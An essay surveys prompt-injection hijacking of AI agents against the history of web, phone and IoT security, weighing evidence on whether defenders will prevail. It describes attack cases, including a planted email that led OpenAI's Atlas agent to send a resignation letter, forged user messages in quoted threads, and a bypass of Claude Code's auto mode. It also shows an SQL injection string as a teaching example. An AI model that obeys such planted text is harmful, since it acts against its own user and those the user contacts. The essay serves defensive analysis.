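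Employees may also keep quiet about attacks. Segal notes that someone who ran malware during a secret job interview can't report the malware without admitting to the interview. He has no information that this happened at Binance. An employee who had switched off an agent's permission checks or connected a tool without approval could have a similar reason to keep quiet.

Incident records can also overstate losses. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that the campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses. But Zscaler's tests produced payments only in a sandbox, and the attacker's wallet contained none of the requested amount.

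How much could be missing depends on what the attacker takes. Large thefts of money are hard to overlook. Binance received an internal alert about the transfers and began investigating during the theft, although AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began. Cryptocurrency payments also leave a public trail, which let Zscaler check the scammer's wallet. Small thefts might escape notice, but only an extremely large number of them would add up to a large sum.

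Stolen data is much easier to miss, because the owner still has it. If someone had used EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it, the targeted employee would have seen an answer from Copilot and had no obvious reason to suspect that a copy of a confidential document had gone elsewhere. The small number of confirmed cases is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals haven't yet made much money from hijacking agents, but only weak evidence that spies haven't hijacked them.

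## What does the history of web, mobile and IoT security suggest?

Agent hijacking is too new for incident records to show a trend, but attackers and defenders have already competed in similar ways over websites, phones and internet-connected devices. Defenders gained most where one company could build a fix into a platform that other people had to use. Well-understood flaws lasted for decades where every developer or buyer had to act separately.

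### SQL injection

Most websites keep their data in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into an ordinary form, and the site passes it to the database as part of a command. Suppose a shop looks up orders by the customer's name. A programmer can write the query in two ways:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
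"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?", [name]
```

The first line joins the visitor's text to the command. Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as their name makes the condition true for every row and gets everyone's orders. The second line is a parameterised query, which sends the database the command with a placeholder and the name as a separate value. The database then looks for a customer with that exact name and finds nobody.

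A hacker magazine described SQL injection in 1998. MySQL, a popular database, has supported parameterised queries, which keep user input separate from commands, since 2004, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. These queries fully protect any value passed this way and take almost no extra work to write. Yet David C dates the peak of the attacks to around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches then led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

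SQL injection can still do great damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer product used by companies. The attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to a count by the security company Emsisoft, cited in Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). These organisations could have written all their own queries correctly and still lost data, because the mistake was in a supplier's product.

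### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is a similar attack on web pages. If a site displays visitors' comments carelessly, an attacker can post a comment containing code, and the browser of everyone who reads the page will run it. The code has the reader's access to the site, so it can read their private messages or steal the token that keeps them logged in. XSS resembles indirect prompt injection more closely than SQL injection does, because the attacker plants content and waits for a victim's software to act on it.

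The basic defence is escaping, which replaces the characters that mark code with harmless equivalents. Most modern frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build sites, escape text automatically. Microsoft's *Fixing the script* (2026) explains why this hasn't been enough. Text can turn into code in several parts of a page, including links and scripts, and each part needs a different kind of escaping. Programmers also turn off escaping for some text, or write scripts that change the page inside the browser after the escaping has happened.

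A second defence, content security policy, is designed on the assumption that some malicious code will reach the page. The site specifies which scripts the browser may run, and the browser blocks the rest. Few sites adopted it quickly. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarises earlier surveys. One found that only 815 of the million most popular sites enforced a policy. Another survey followed 10,000 leading sites from 2012 to 2018. Of those that adopted a policy, 56% never left a trial mode in which the browser reports violations but blocks nothing.

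Other companies' code made it harder for websites to enforce strict security policies. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites research on third-party content which found that 86% of sites couldn't enforce a strict policy, because scripts on their pages added code in a form the policy would block. Companies that connect agents to many outside tools may also find strict limits hard to enforce.

Google got much further with its own products. It gave its programmers shared tools that make it hard to build a page or a query unsafely. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that common flaws fell drastically across hundreds of Google applications, in some cases to nearly zero. Another measure, Trusted Types, prevents the browser from turning ordinary text into code unless an approved function has processed it. Google reported finding no XSS of the type that Trusted Types targets in the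 applications it had converted.

Browser makers can sometimes protect every site at once. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser is a confused deputy because it uses the visitor's authority for the attacker's purpose. Browser makers responded by changing a default so that browsers no longer attach login cookies to most such requests. *Fetch Me If You Can* describes another survey, of 500,000 sites, in which fewer than 19% had chosen a setting themselves by March 2021. In browsers with the new default, the other sites got the protection without doing anything.

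### Did the known fixes end these flaws?

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of flaw by how often they appear in the public CVE catalogue and how severe they are. Cross-site scripting (XSS) came first, SQL injection second and cross-site request forgery third. Helme, in *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, counted about 39,000 records behind the list, of which 7,303 were for XSS. XSS has been in the top four in every edition since 2010. Helme's company sells monitoring for content security policies, but the counts come from public data.

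Even a company with Microsoft's money and expertise still has cross-site scripting (XSS) flaws. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports more than 970 XSS cases in the company's products between January 2024 and mid-2025. In the year to July 2025, XSS made up 15% of all cases Microsoft rated important or critical.

But not every reported flaw is used in an attack, so the table compares Helme's counts with the number of flaws in MITRE's data that are known to have been exploited.

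| Type of flaw | Records | Known to be exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 7,303 | 7 | 1 in 1,043 |
| SQL injection | 3,758 | 4 | 1 in 940 |
| Use after free (a memory error) | 642 | 14 | 1 in 46 |
| Operating-system command injection | 748 | 20 | 1 in 37 |

Attackers seem to prefer flaws that give them control of a whole machine. When MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* ranked only exploited flaws, XSS dropped to tenth and SQL injection fell out of the top ten. Undetected attacks may explain some of this drop. The KEV catalogue also mostly covers products that many customers use, so it misses attacks on flaws in a company's own website.

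The counts can't show whether code is getting worse, either. Records for XSS rose by more than 3,000 in a year and those for SQL injection by almost 1,000, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) attributes part of the rise to a larger catalogue and missing labels in the previous year's data. Other evidence suggests the typical website has become safer. According to heise's *Awareness for Web Security*, injection fell to fifth place in the 2025 ranking by OWASP, a nonprofit that studies web security. The category had always been in the top three before, and since 2021 it has also included XSS.

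A flaw can become rare among websites while the number of recorded cases reaches a new high, because there is so much more software. Agent hijacking could follow the same pattern, with fewer hijackings per agent but more in total.

### Why prompt injection may be harder to fix

In his December 2025 article, David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect an equivalent fix. A database can process commands and values separately, so a parameterised query prevents a value from being run as a command. A language model has no such separation. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. Marking the CV as data makes the model less likely to obey the instruction, but the model still doesn't process instructions and data separately.

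He concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection and should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. He has more hope for monitoring, since an attacker will probably need several tries and failed tool calls may be an early warning.

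The argument is strong for the model but applies less to the software around it. CaMeL, the nearest counterpart to parameterised queries, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. David C cites CaMeL and recommends similar limits. He also endorses Willison and Baibhav Bista's rule that when a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to that outsider's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do.

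That rule would stop most hijackings, but it would also stop the assistant from doing much with the email. SQL programmers didn't face this tradeoff, because a parameterised query finds the same orders as an unsafe one. The strongest fixes for agents so far make the product less useful, so companies will probably adopt them more slowly.

Agent developers can train a model to resist injected commands, which database developers could not do with a database. For example, OpenAI cut the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks by about 94% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Progress can therefore continue without a complete fix, although it depends on which attacks developers have anticipated.

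David C's main worry is that companies will build AI into most of their applications before they deal with prompt injection, as they did with SQL and SQL injection, and that a similar wave of breaches will follow. SQL injection took about 12 years to peak after its first public description. If prompt injection took as long from September 2022, when Willison named it, it would peak around 2034. One case is a weak basis for a date, and the delay depends heavily on who has to install the defences.

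### How phones limited malicious apps

On a traditional desktop computer, a program can usually open any file its user can. Apple and Google gave phone apps much less access from the start. Each app runs in a sandbox, can't normally read another app's data, and needs permission to use the camera or the contact list. Android at first asked for all of an app's permissions at installation. Since 2015 it has asked for the sensitive ones when the app first needs them, which gives the user a better idea of what each is for.

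Both companies also review apps before offering them in their stores and can remove an app later. Malicious apps still get through, but the sandbox limits the damage. A malicious game can't simply copy the messages in a banking app. An attacker generally has to combine several flaws in the operating system to take over the whole phone, and an update that fixes any one of them can break the attack.

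Apple can send an update to every supported iPhone at once, but most Android updates go through phone makers first, which delays them. Since 2019, Google has reduced this delay by turning parts of Android into modules it can update itself.

Updates carry over to agents better than any other part of this history, since a developer can change a hosted model or its safeguards for everyone at once. Store review suits the tools and extensions that people add to an agent, because a reviewer can examine them before release, but it doesn't cover the emails and web pages an agent reads, which outsiders write after the review is over.

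Sandboxes work well for coding agents, but not for general assistants. People want an assistant because it can move information between their email, calendar and files, and a phone's sandbox is designed to stop apps from doing that freely. The assistant also holds most of the permissions that a phone would divide among separate apps, and it constantly reads messages from strangers.

### What exploit prices can tell us

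Some brokers buy unknown flaws, mainly to resell them to governments, and publish what they will pay. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. By 2019 it was offering $2 million for an iPhone attack that needed no action from the victim, and $2.5 million for the Android equivalent. In 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone attacks.

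Prices may be rising because phones are becoming harder to break into, or because governments want the attacks more. These prices are advertised offers, and the actual sales are secret. Supply can also change quickly. In 2020, Zerodium stopped buying some kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because it had received so many.

The price of an attack also differs from the cost per victim. An attack that costs $5 million and compromises 1,000 phones costs $5,000 per phone, which a spy agency might pay but an ordinary thief would not. The thief has cheaper methods, such as persuading someone to install a fake banking app or read out a login code. High exploit prices show that one route into a phone has become expensive, but the cheapest route may cost the same as before.

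Agent hijacking has no comparable public market, so the closest thing to a price is the prize money in competitions. Gray Swan's 2025 competition offered $40,000 and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 each. That understates the cost of the work, because contestants also took part for interest and reputation, and one good idea could produce dozens of similar attacks. But the gap between $5 and $5 million is so large that hijacking an agent in 2025 was clearly much cheaper than taking over a phone. The best current models would cost more to attack than the 2025 ones.

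### How Android reduced its memory flaws

Many of the flaws that let attackers take over a phone are mistakes in how a program uses memory. For instance, a program might reserve too little space for an image, so that a specially made file overwrites whatever is stored next to it. The older languages C and C++ allow this kind of mistake. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety*, such bugs have been the largest source of Android's security flaws since its first release.

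Google responded by writing more of its new code in Rust, a language that prevents most of these mistakes, while leaving much of the old code in place. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google's programmers added very little Rust until 2022, but in the first nine months of 2025 they added slightly more Rust than C++.

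Memory flaws can fall as a share of all flaws just because other flaws become more common, so their density is better evidence. Vander Stoep estimates about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++ code, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in 5 million lines, which is a tiny sample. But even 5.6 flaws, the upper end of a standard confidence interval for a count of one, would make the density roughly 900 times lower than in C and C++. People have also had less time to find flaws in the newer code, though that could hardly explain such a big difference.

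Google caught the one Rust flaw before release. Android's memory allocator, the software that hands out memory to programs, puts protected gaps around large blocks, which would have stopped anyone from exploiting the flaw. Android thus had a second defence that didn't depend on the first.

Switching to Rust also saved work. Medium and large changes written in Rust were about a quarter as likely to need reversing as those in C++, and reviewers spent 25% less time on Rust code. Programmers therefore had a reason to switch even if they didn't care about security. Strict agent defences usually have the opposite effect, because they cause the agent to complete fewer tasks.

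Progress against memory flaws also accumulates, while progress from model training may not. A repaired flaw in old C++ code normally stays repaired, and new Rust code adds very few memory flaws. A new AI model can respond differently from its predecessor to the same text, so developers have to test its resistance to hijacking again.

### Mirai and default passwords

The Internet of Things, or IoT, consists of everyday devices with an internet connection, such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of them. Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, describe how it spread:

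1. An infected device contacted random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins.
2. It tried ten combinations of username and password, chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that the owner had never changed.
3. If one worked, it sent the address and password to the attacker's server.
4. Another program logged in and installed Mirai, and the new device began searching as well.

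Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Its operators used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. An attack on the security journalist Brian Krebs's site reached 623 gigabits per second, and another on the internet company Dyn made it hard to reach Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. The number of infected devices had fallen to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, according to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*. By then the source code was public, and dozens of variants were competing for the same devices.

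None of this required much skill. Restarting a device removed the infection, but a device that kept the same password could soon catch it again. Many devices had no practical way to receive updates, and their owners would have had little reason to look for one, since an infected camera kept working. Other people suffered most of the harm. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5% of the infected devices, while half of the targets were in the United States. A buyer who paid extra for a secure camera would mainly have been protecting strangers, so manufacturers had little to gain from making one.

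A variant of Mirai caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom by attacking its customers' routers, but the company repaired them quickly and with little effort from customers because it could update them automatically. Antonakakis and colleagues contrast the IoT with desktop computers and phones, where a few security-conscious companies control the most sensitive software.

Agent users have a stronger reason to care about security than camera owners did, because a hijacked agent usually harms its own user first. But most people can't judge how well an agent resists attacks, and even specialists struggle to compare test results from different companies. Some of the harm reaches others, as when a hijacked email assistant sends phishing messages to the user's contacts.

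### What the IoT laws require

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act took effect for consumer devices in April 2024, more than seven years after Mirai. It bans default passwords that are easy to guess or shared by every unit of a product. Manufacturers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The law doesn't set a minimum period, so a company can comply by committing to a very short one. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

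The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software as well as devices. It requires manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began in September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027, 11 years after Mirai.

There is little evidence yet that either law has reduced attacks, though the laws may have prevented some infections. Mirai declined long before they took effect. The UK rules apply to new products, but old devices stay in use for years, and attackers can recruit devices in countries that have no such law. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare reported an attack of about 30 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet that includes hijacked routers and cameras. That attack was nearly 50 times as large as the one on Krebs's site.

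The ban on shared passwords is probably the most effective rule, because it removes the weakness that Mirai used and inspectors can easily check compliance. It won't help against other weaknesses. Antonakakis and colleagues expected attackers to move on to software flaws once passwords improved, and fixing those requires updates. An equivalent rule for agents might ban default account-wide permissions like the ones behind AgentCorruption. A general requirement that developers prevent prompt injection would be far harder to meet or enforce.

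### The conditions under which defenders gained

Four conditions recur in these histories. A structural fix makes a whole type of attack impossible or very difficult, however the attacker words it. Control of the platform lets one company apply the fix for everyone, and fast updates deliver it before attackers gain much from the flaw. Liability makes the people who could prevent the harm pay for it.

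| | Structural fix | Control of the platform | Fast updates | Liability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Yes | Little | Varies | Weak | Rare in websites after about two decades, but not gone |
| XSS across the web | Partial | Some, through browsers | Varies | Weak | Still the most reported flaw |
| XSS in Google's own applications | Yes | Strong | Yes | Weak | Close to zero in some cases |
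| Android memory flaws | Yes, for new code | Strong | Moderate | Weak | From over 70% to under 20% of flaws in six years |
| IoT default passwords | Yes | Very little | Rare | Almost none until 2024 | Large botnets persist |

The two rows on XSS are the most useful comparison. The attack was the same and the defences were public, but Google could require its programmers to use them, while nobody could require this across the whole web. That may not explain the whole difference, because Google also has unusually skilled staff and reported its own success figures. But skill alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Microsoft still finds hundreds of cases a year.

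A structural fix can take decades to spread when no one can impose it, as happened with SQL injection. It is harder to judge what happens when someone could impose a fix but no structural fix exists, because none of these histories is a clear example. Many agents are in that position. The evidence that liability improves security is the weakest, since Android improved without much liability and the IoT laws are too recent to assess. Liability probably matters most where the other three conditions are missing and nobody has a commercial reason to supply them.

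### Which agents meet these conditions?

The answer depends on who runs the agent. With a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT, the developer runs both the model and the harness on its own servers. With a self-hosted agent, such as OpenClaw, a user or company runs the harness and decides what it can access, though the model may still be hosted. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't change the copies already in use.

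**Hosted agents** meet two of the conditions well. The developer controls the platform and can update it quickly, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but has less control over the tools that customers connect. The structural fix is only partial, because the designs that offer guarantees work best for narrow, predictable tasks. Hosted agents have the advantages that helped phones, but they lack a fix as easy and complete as the one Rust provided for memory flaws. They should improve faster than websites did, but each improvement will protect less reliably against new attacks.

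**Self-hosted agents** are more like ordinary business software. If they use a hosted model, they benefit whenever its developer makes it more resistant to hijacking. But the owner is responsible for the sandbox, permissions and harness, and many owners will neglect them, just as many businesses are slow to install security updates. A careful company can still make a self-hosted agent safer than a hosted one by giving it a single job and almost no access.

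**Open-weight models** are in the weakest position. Old versions can remain in use for years after the developer publishes a better one, like the cameras that Mirai infected. An attacker can also download the same model and practise on it privately, so nobody else sees the failed attempts. Architectural defences work with these models too, but somebody has to install and maintain them for every agent.

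Liability is weak for all three. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will treat software as a product for which manufacturers can be liable. It covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own, which are the most likely results of a hijacking. The Cyber Resilience Act generally covers agents that companies sell as programs to install, but not agents that people use only through a website, nor free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. So users will have to rely mostly on contracts and on developers' concern for their reputation, which give the least protection to people whose agent has no identifiable company behind it.

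## Why do informed people disagree about who will win?

Informed people disagree partly because the history of computer security supports more than one forecast. Agents meet only some of the conditions under which defenders gained on attackers in the past. People also mean different things by winning. Someone can believe that developers will never fully prevent prompt injection and still expect each use of an agent to become safer.

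### Can developers prevent prompt injection completely?

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The company's automated attacker had recently found a way to take over its Atlas browser agent with a planted email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent using attacks like this one, and it expects that continuing to find attacks and defend against them will make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

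The security expert Bruce Schneier has become less pessimistic. In August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". By July 2026 he still considered prevention impossible in the general case, but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". He therefore agrees with OpenAI on the main points, even though OpenAI sells agents and he warns people about them.

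A few people are more optimistic than either. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 2026, attacks failed in all 129 scenarios, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who put the attack success rate at about zero when the model's training, the probes and auto mode work together.

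Within weeks of Cherny's figure, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that got past auto mode 80% of the time, by Rehberger's count. The attack disguised the harmful step as routine file handling. Cherny's figure covered only the attacks that Anthropic had tried, which did not include this one.

### What the impossibility proofs show

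Calling injections impossible to prevent suggests that somebody has proved it. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that the paper used to support this claim was about jailbreaks, not injections. The same objection applies to a proof that NIST, the US standards agency, publicised in June 2026.

The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. The paper treats an AI system's guardrails as a checker for proving statements about prompts. It concludes that any finite set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through. Most of its examples are jailbreaks, such as a user disguising a request for bomb-making instructions.

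The proof doesn't establish even that much. The statement the checker can't prove concerns the length of the shortest program that could print a particular prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. A filter that blocked everything would let no attack through, yet the theorem would apply to it too. Vassilev may still be right that attackers can beat any useful filter, but the evidence for that is experience with filters. The practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks until finding another costs more than attackers can afford, is sensible either way.

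Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, deal with injection directly. They start from the fact that an ordinary model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same internal space. Let d measure how far apart the two kinds of internal state are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier mislabels a state with probability:

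(1 − d) / 2

At d = 0.98, for example, it is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues then point out that developers can train a model on only a finite number of wordings of a request, while an attacker can word it in endless ways. Good behaviour on the training wordings doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

That is also true of any complex program that people check only by testing examples. The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish whether a model will fail once in ten attempts or once in a billion. Its definition of security also fits hijacking poorly. It requires only that a model make the same decision about a request however someone words it, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction would pass.

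Pant and colleagues exempt systems that decide on tool calls outside the model, as CaMeL does. A proof about such systems can even favour the defender. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* considers software that permanently removes the tools an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The paper proves that this prevents leaks beyond those its definition allows, under simplifying assumptions such as that each injection triggers a single tool call. Under this rule, an email assistant could not reply to a stranger's message after reading it.

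### When true and false requests look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the best argument that prompt injection has no complete solution, and that argument doesn't depend on how models work. Sahar Abdelnabi also co-wrote the 2023 paper that first analysed indirect injection in detail.

One example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Even if the agent knows that the email is outside data, it still needs to know whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will refuse genuine refunds, but if it believes them, anyone can get money by lying.

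The proof uses two situations that look identical to the agent after it has made every available check. In one the request is genuine, and in the other an attacker made it up. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability p. It carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. An agent that falls for 5% of these attacks must refuse 95% of the genuine requests that look the same.

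Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how easily an attacker can create this kind of confusion. They told an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read and summarise, then had a second copy of the model write emails meant to make it send a message. Ordinary emails claiming authority worked in 0.67% of cases. When the attacker could revise its email up to 15 times in each of three runs, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, often with its first email. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread. The best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

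Training against ordinary injections didn't help in a related test. When an email claimed authority, Meta's SecAlign-70B replied without the user's permission in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the Llama model it came from. SecAlign also replied more often to emails that made no such claim, so it seems to have become worse at staying within the limits of its task in general.

The best reply is that agents can check more than these agents did. The harness has its own record of what the user typed, which no email can change. Software that accepted the user's permission only from that record would have stopped the forged messages. A company could check the department head's approval in its expenses system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks can settle particular cases. Their theorem doesn't establish how often two indistinguishable situations will arise, but they expect such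 situations to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

Clearer instructions also help. In another of their tests, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to write to an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but never did so when the user had said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced GPT-5.2's rate from 65% to 12%.

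Accepting some losses can make sense even where no check is possible. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is false, handling a genuine one is worth $5 to the company, and paying a false one costs $500. An agent that acts on all 1,000 produces $4,995 of value and loses $500. Companies already make this kind of calculation about fraud. The theorem implies that some losses will continue, but we can't infer from it whether they will grow.

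### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Some people hope instead that researchers will redesign the model so it can tell instructions from data. In *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) predicted that somebody would manage this one day. The most direct attempt so far is ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) built into six small open models.

A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a web page. ASIDE rotates the embedding of every token that comes from data. It splits the list into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software around the model chooses which tokens to rotate by where they came from, so an attacker can't prevent the rotation through clever wording.

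Zverev and colleagues then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no attacks among the examples. The comparison models got the same training and used written markers to separate instructions from data. The table shows how often indirect injections succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Ordinary models | ASIDE models |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, coding tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
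| StruQ, in-distribution cases | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution cases | 45.0% | 36.0% |

The models remained about as useful as before. Another experiment confirmed that the rotation caused the improvement. When the researchers gave the planted instructions ordinary embeddings, the model obeyed them almost twice as often.

ASIDE helped some models much more than others. In the last row, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen 3 and Mistral, while the other four models still failed about half the time. The rotation labels text reliably, but the model still has to learn to act on the label. The tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. An adaptive attacker might succeed considerably more often, and a leading model trained this way might resist more attacks.

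Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the false refund request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separation a key research problem and leaves open whether it can be achieved. According to the paper, separation should prevent many injections, but false data could still end up in a tool call even if the agent obeyed no outside instructions. ASIDE and similar designs are therefore a good answer to the argument that models can't distinguish instructions from data, but a much weaker answer to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument.

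### Who gains more from stronger AI?

Most forecasts also depend on whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined this for cyberattacks in general. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists 44 expected effects and finds no single answer.

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) explains what could give attackers or defenders the advantage. Attackers depend on originality and can tolerate mistakes, while defenders need reliability, because a faulty fix can do as much damage as an attack. Lohn thinks that AI developers currently get more credit for new abilities than for consistency, which favours attackers. But defenders design the systems that attackers target, so they can slow down suspicious activity or require a person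 to confirm dangerous steps, which reduces the attackers' advantage in speed. For example, a developer could limit how many new recipients an agent may write to in an hour.

Lohn later became more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which Lohn argues that layered defences break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale. Schneier trusts layers more. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes injection as only the first step of an attack, so defenders still have chances to stop the later ones. The two views conflict most where the layers are AI models, because an attacker can search for text that gets past all of them, which doesn't work against a permission the agent lacks.

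*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that AI agents change the economics of cybercrime because an attacker can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so even a very low success rate can be profitable. Safeguards on commercial models won't prevent this, because criminals can run open-weight models and remove their safeguards.

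OpenAI replies that a developer can run the same search with better information. Its automated attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and can test an attack in a simulator before committing to it. It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Zhuo and colleagues similarly recommend that defenders build their own attacking agents and keep them in controlled settings. The pessimists and optimists here mostly agree on the remedy but disagree about how many defenders will adopt it.

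**Early access and slow updates.** Leading developers can use their best models before anyone else, while open-weight models are some months behind. This head start helps an agent's users only if the fix reaches them before it runs out. Suppose that a leading model can find a certain attack in January and an open-weight model can find it in July. If the developer finds it first and updates its hosted agents in March, ordinary criminals never get to use it. A company that installs the fix the following January is exposed for six months. In general:

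months exposed = months until the fix is installed − months of head start

If the result is negative, there is no exposure. The calculation assumes that the developer finds the attack and that no attacker has access to a leading model.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to leave many organisations more vulnerable to attack. These "trailing-edge organizations" rely on old software and tend to spend more on security only after an attack. Until now, many have been safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. AI removes that protection. It also helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner, so catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough.

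Providers can fix hosted agents without waiting for their customers, so for agents this warning applies mainly to outdated permissions and old open-weight models. Both sides may be right about different groups of users.

Planted text can also work against attackers' own agents. *Prompt Injections for Defense* (Schneier, 2026) describes "context bombing", in which a defender plants a forbidden request that makes an attacker's agent shut down. Schneier notes that this works only on agents with guardrails, so it will become less useful as attackers switch to models without them.

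### Does the market reward security?

Both sides' technical arguments matter little if companies don't use the defences they have. Lohn sees intense pressure to adopt AI in almost every industry, because it cuts costs and companies fear falling behind. An assistant is also more useful the more it can see and control, which makes it a more valuable target. Anthropic's move to fewer approval requests in Claude Code is consistent with these incentives, although the classifier that replaced them caught more dangerous commands than people did.

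Companies also don't pay for all the harm they cause. Murphy and Stone point out that a company is rarely liable for the costs to its customers when it leaks their email addresses or card numbers, so it has less reason to prevent the leak. The new EU liability rules won't do much to change this, since they don't cover purely financial losses.

Buyers who want security may not get it. Schulhoff argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that guardrail products don't work, and that companies learn little from automated testing tools because these can find successful attacks on any model. The claim about guardrails is too sweeping, since some filters clearly stop many attacks. But if every product fails some test, a customer can't easily tell a good one from a bad one, so the seller of a good one has trouble charging more for it.

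Published scores are the best evidence on the other side. Schneier's July post compared named models on Gray Swan's benchmark as it then stood. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A company choosing between these models would find that gap hard to ignore. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. Competition may have contributed, though OpenAI already had its own reasons to train against GPT-Red.

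These scores measure how well a model resists attacks, but buyers have no similar score for how much a hijacked agent could do with its default permissions. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reduce the attack success rate, but also to grant broader permissions, which increase the possible damage.

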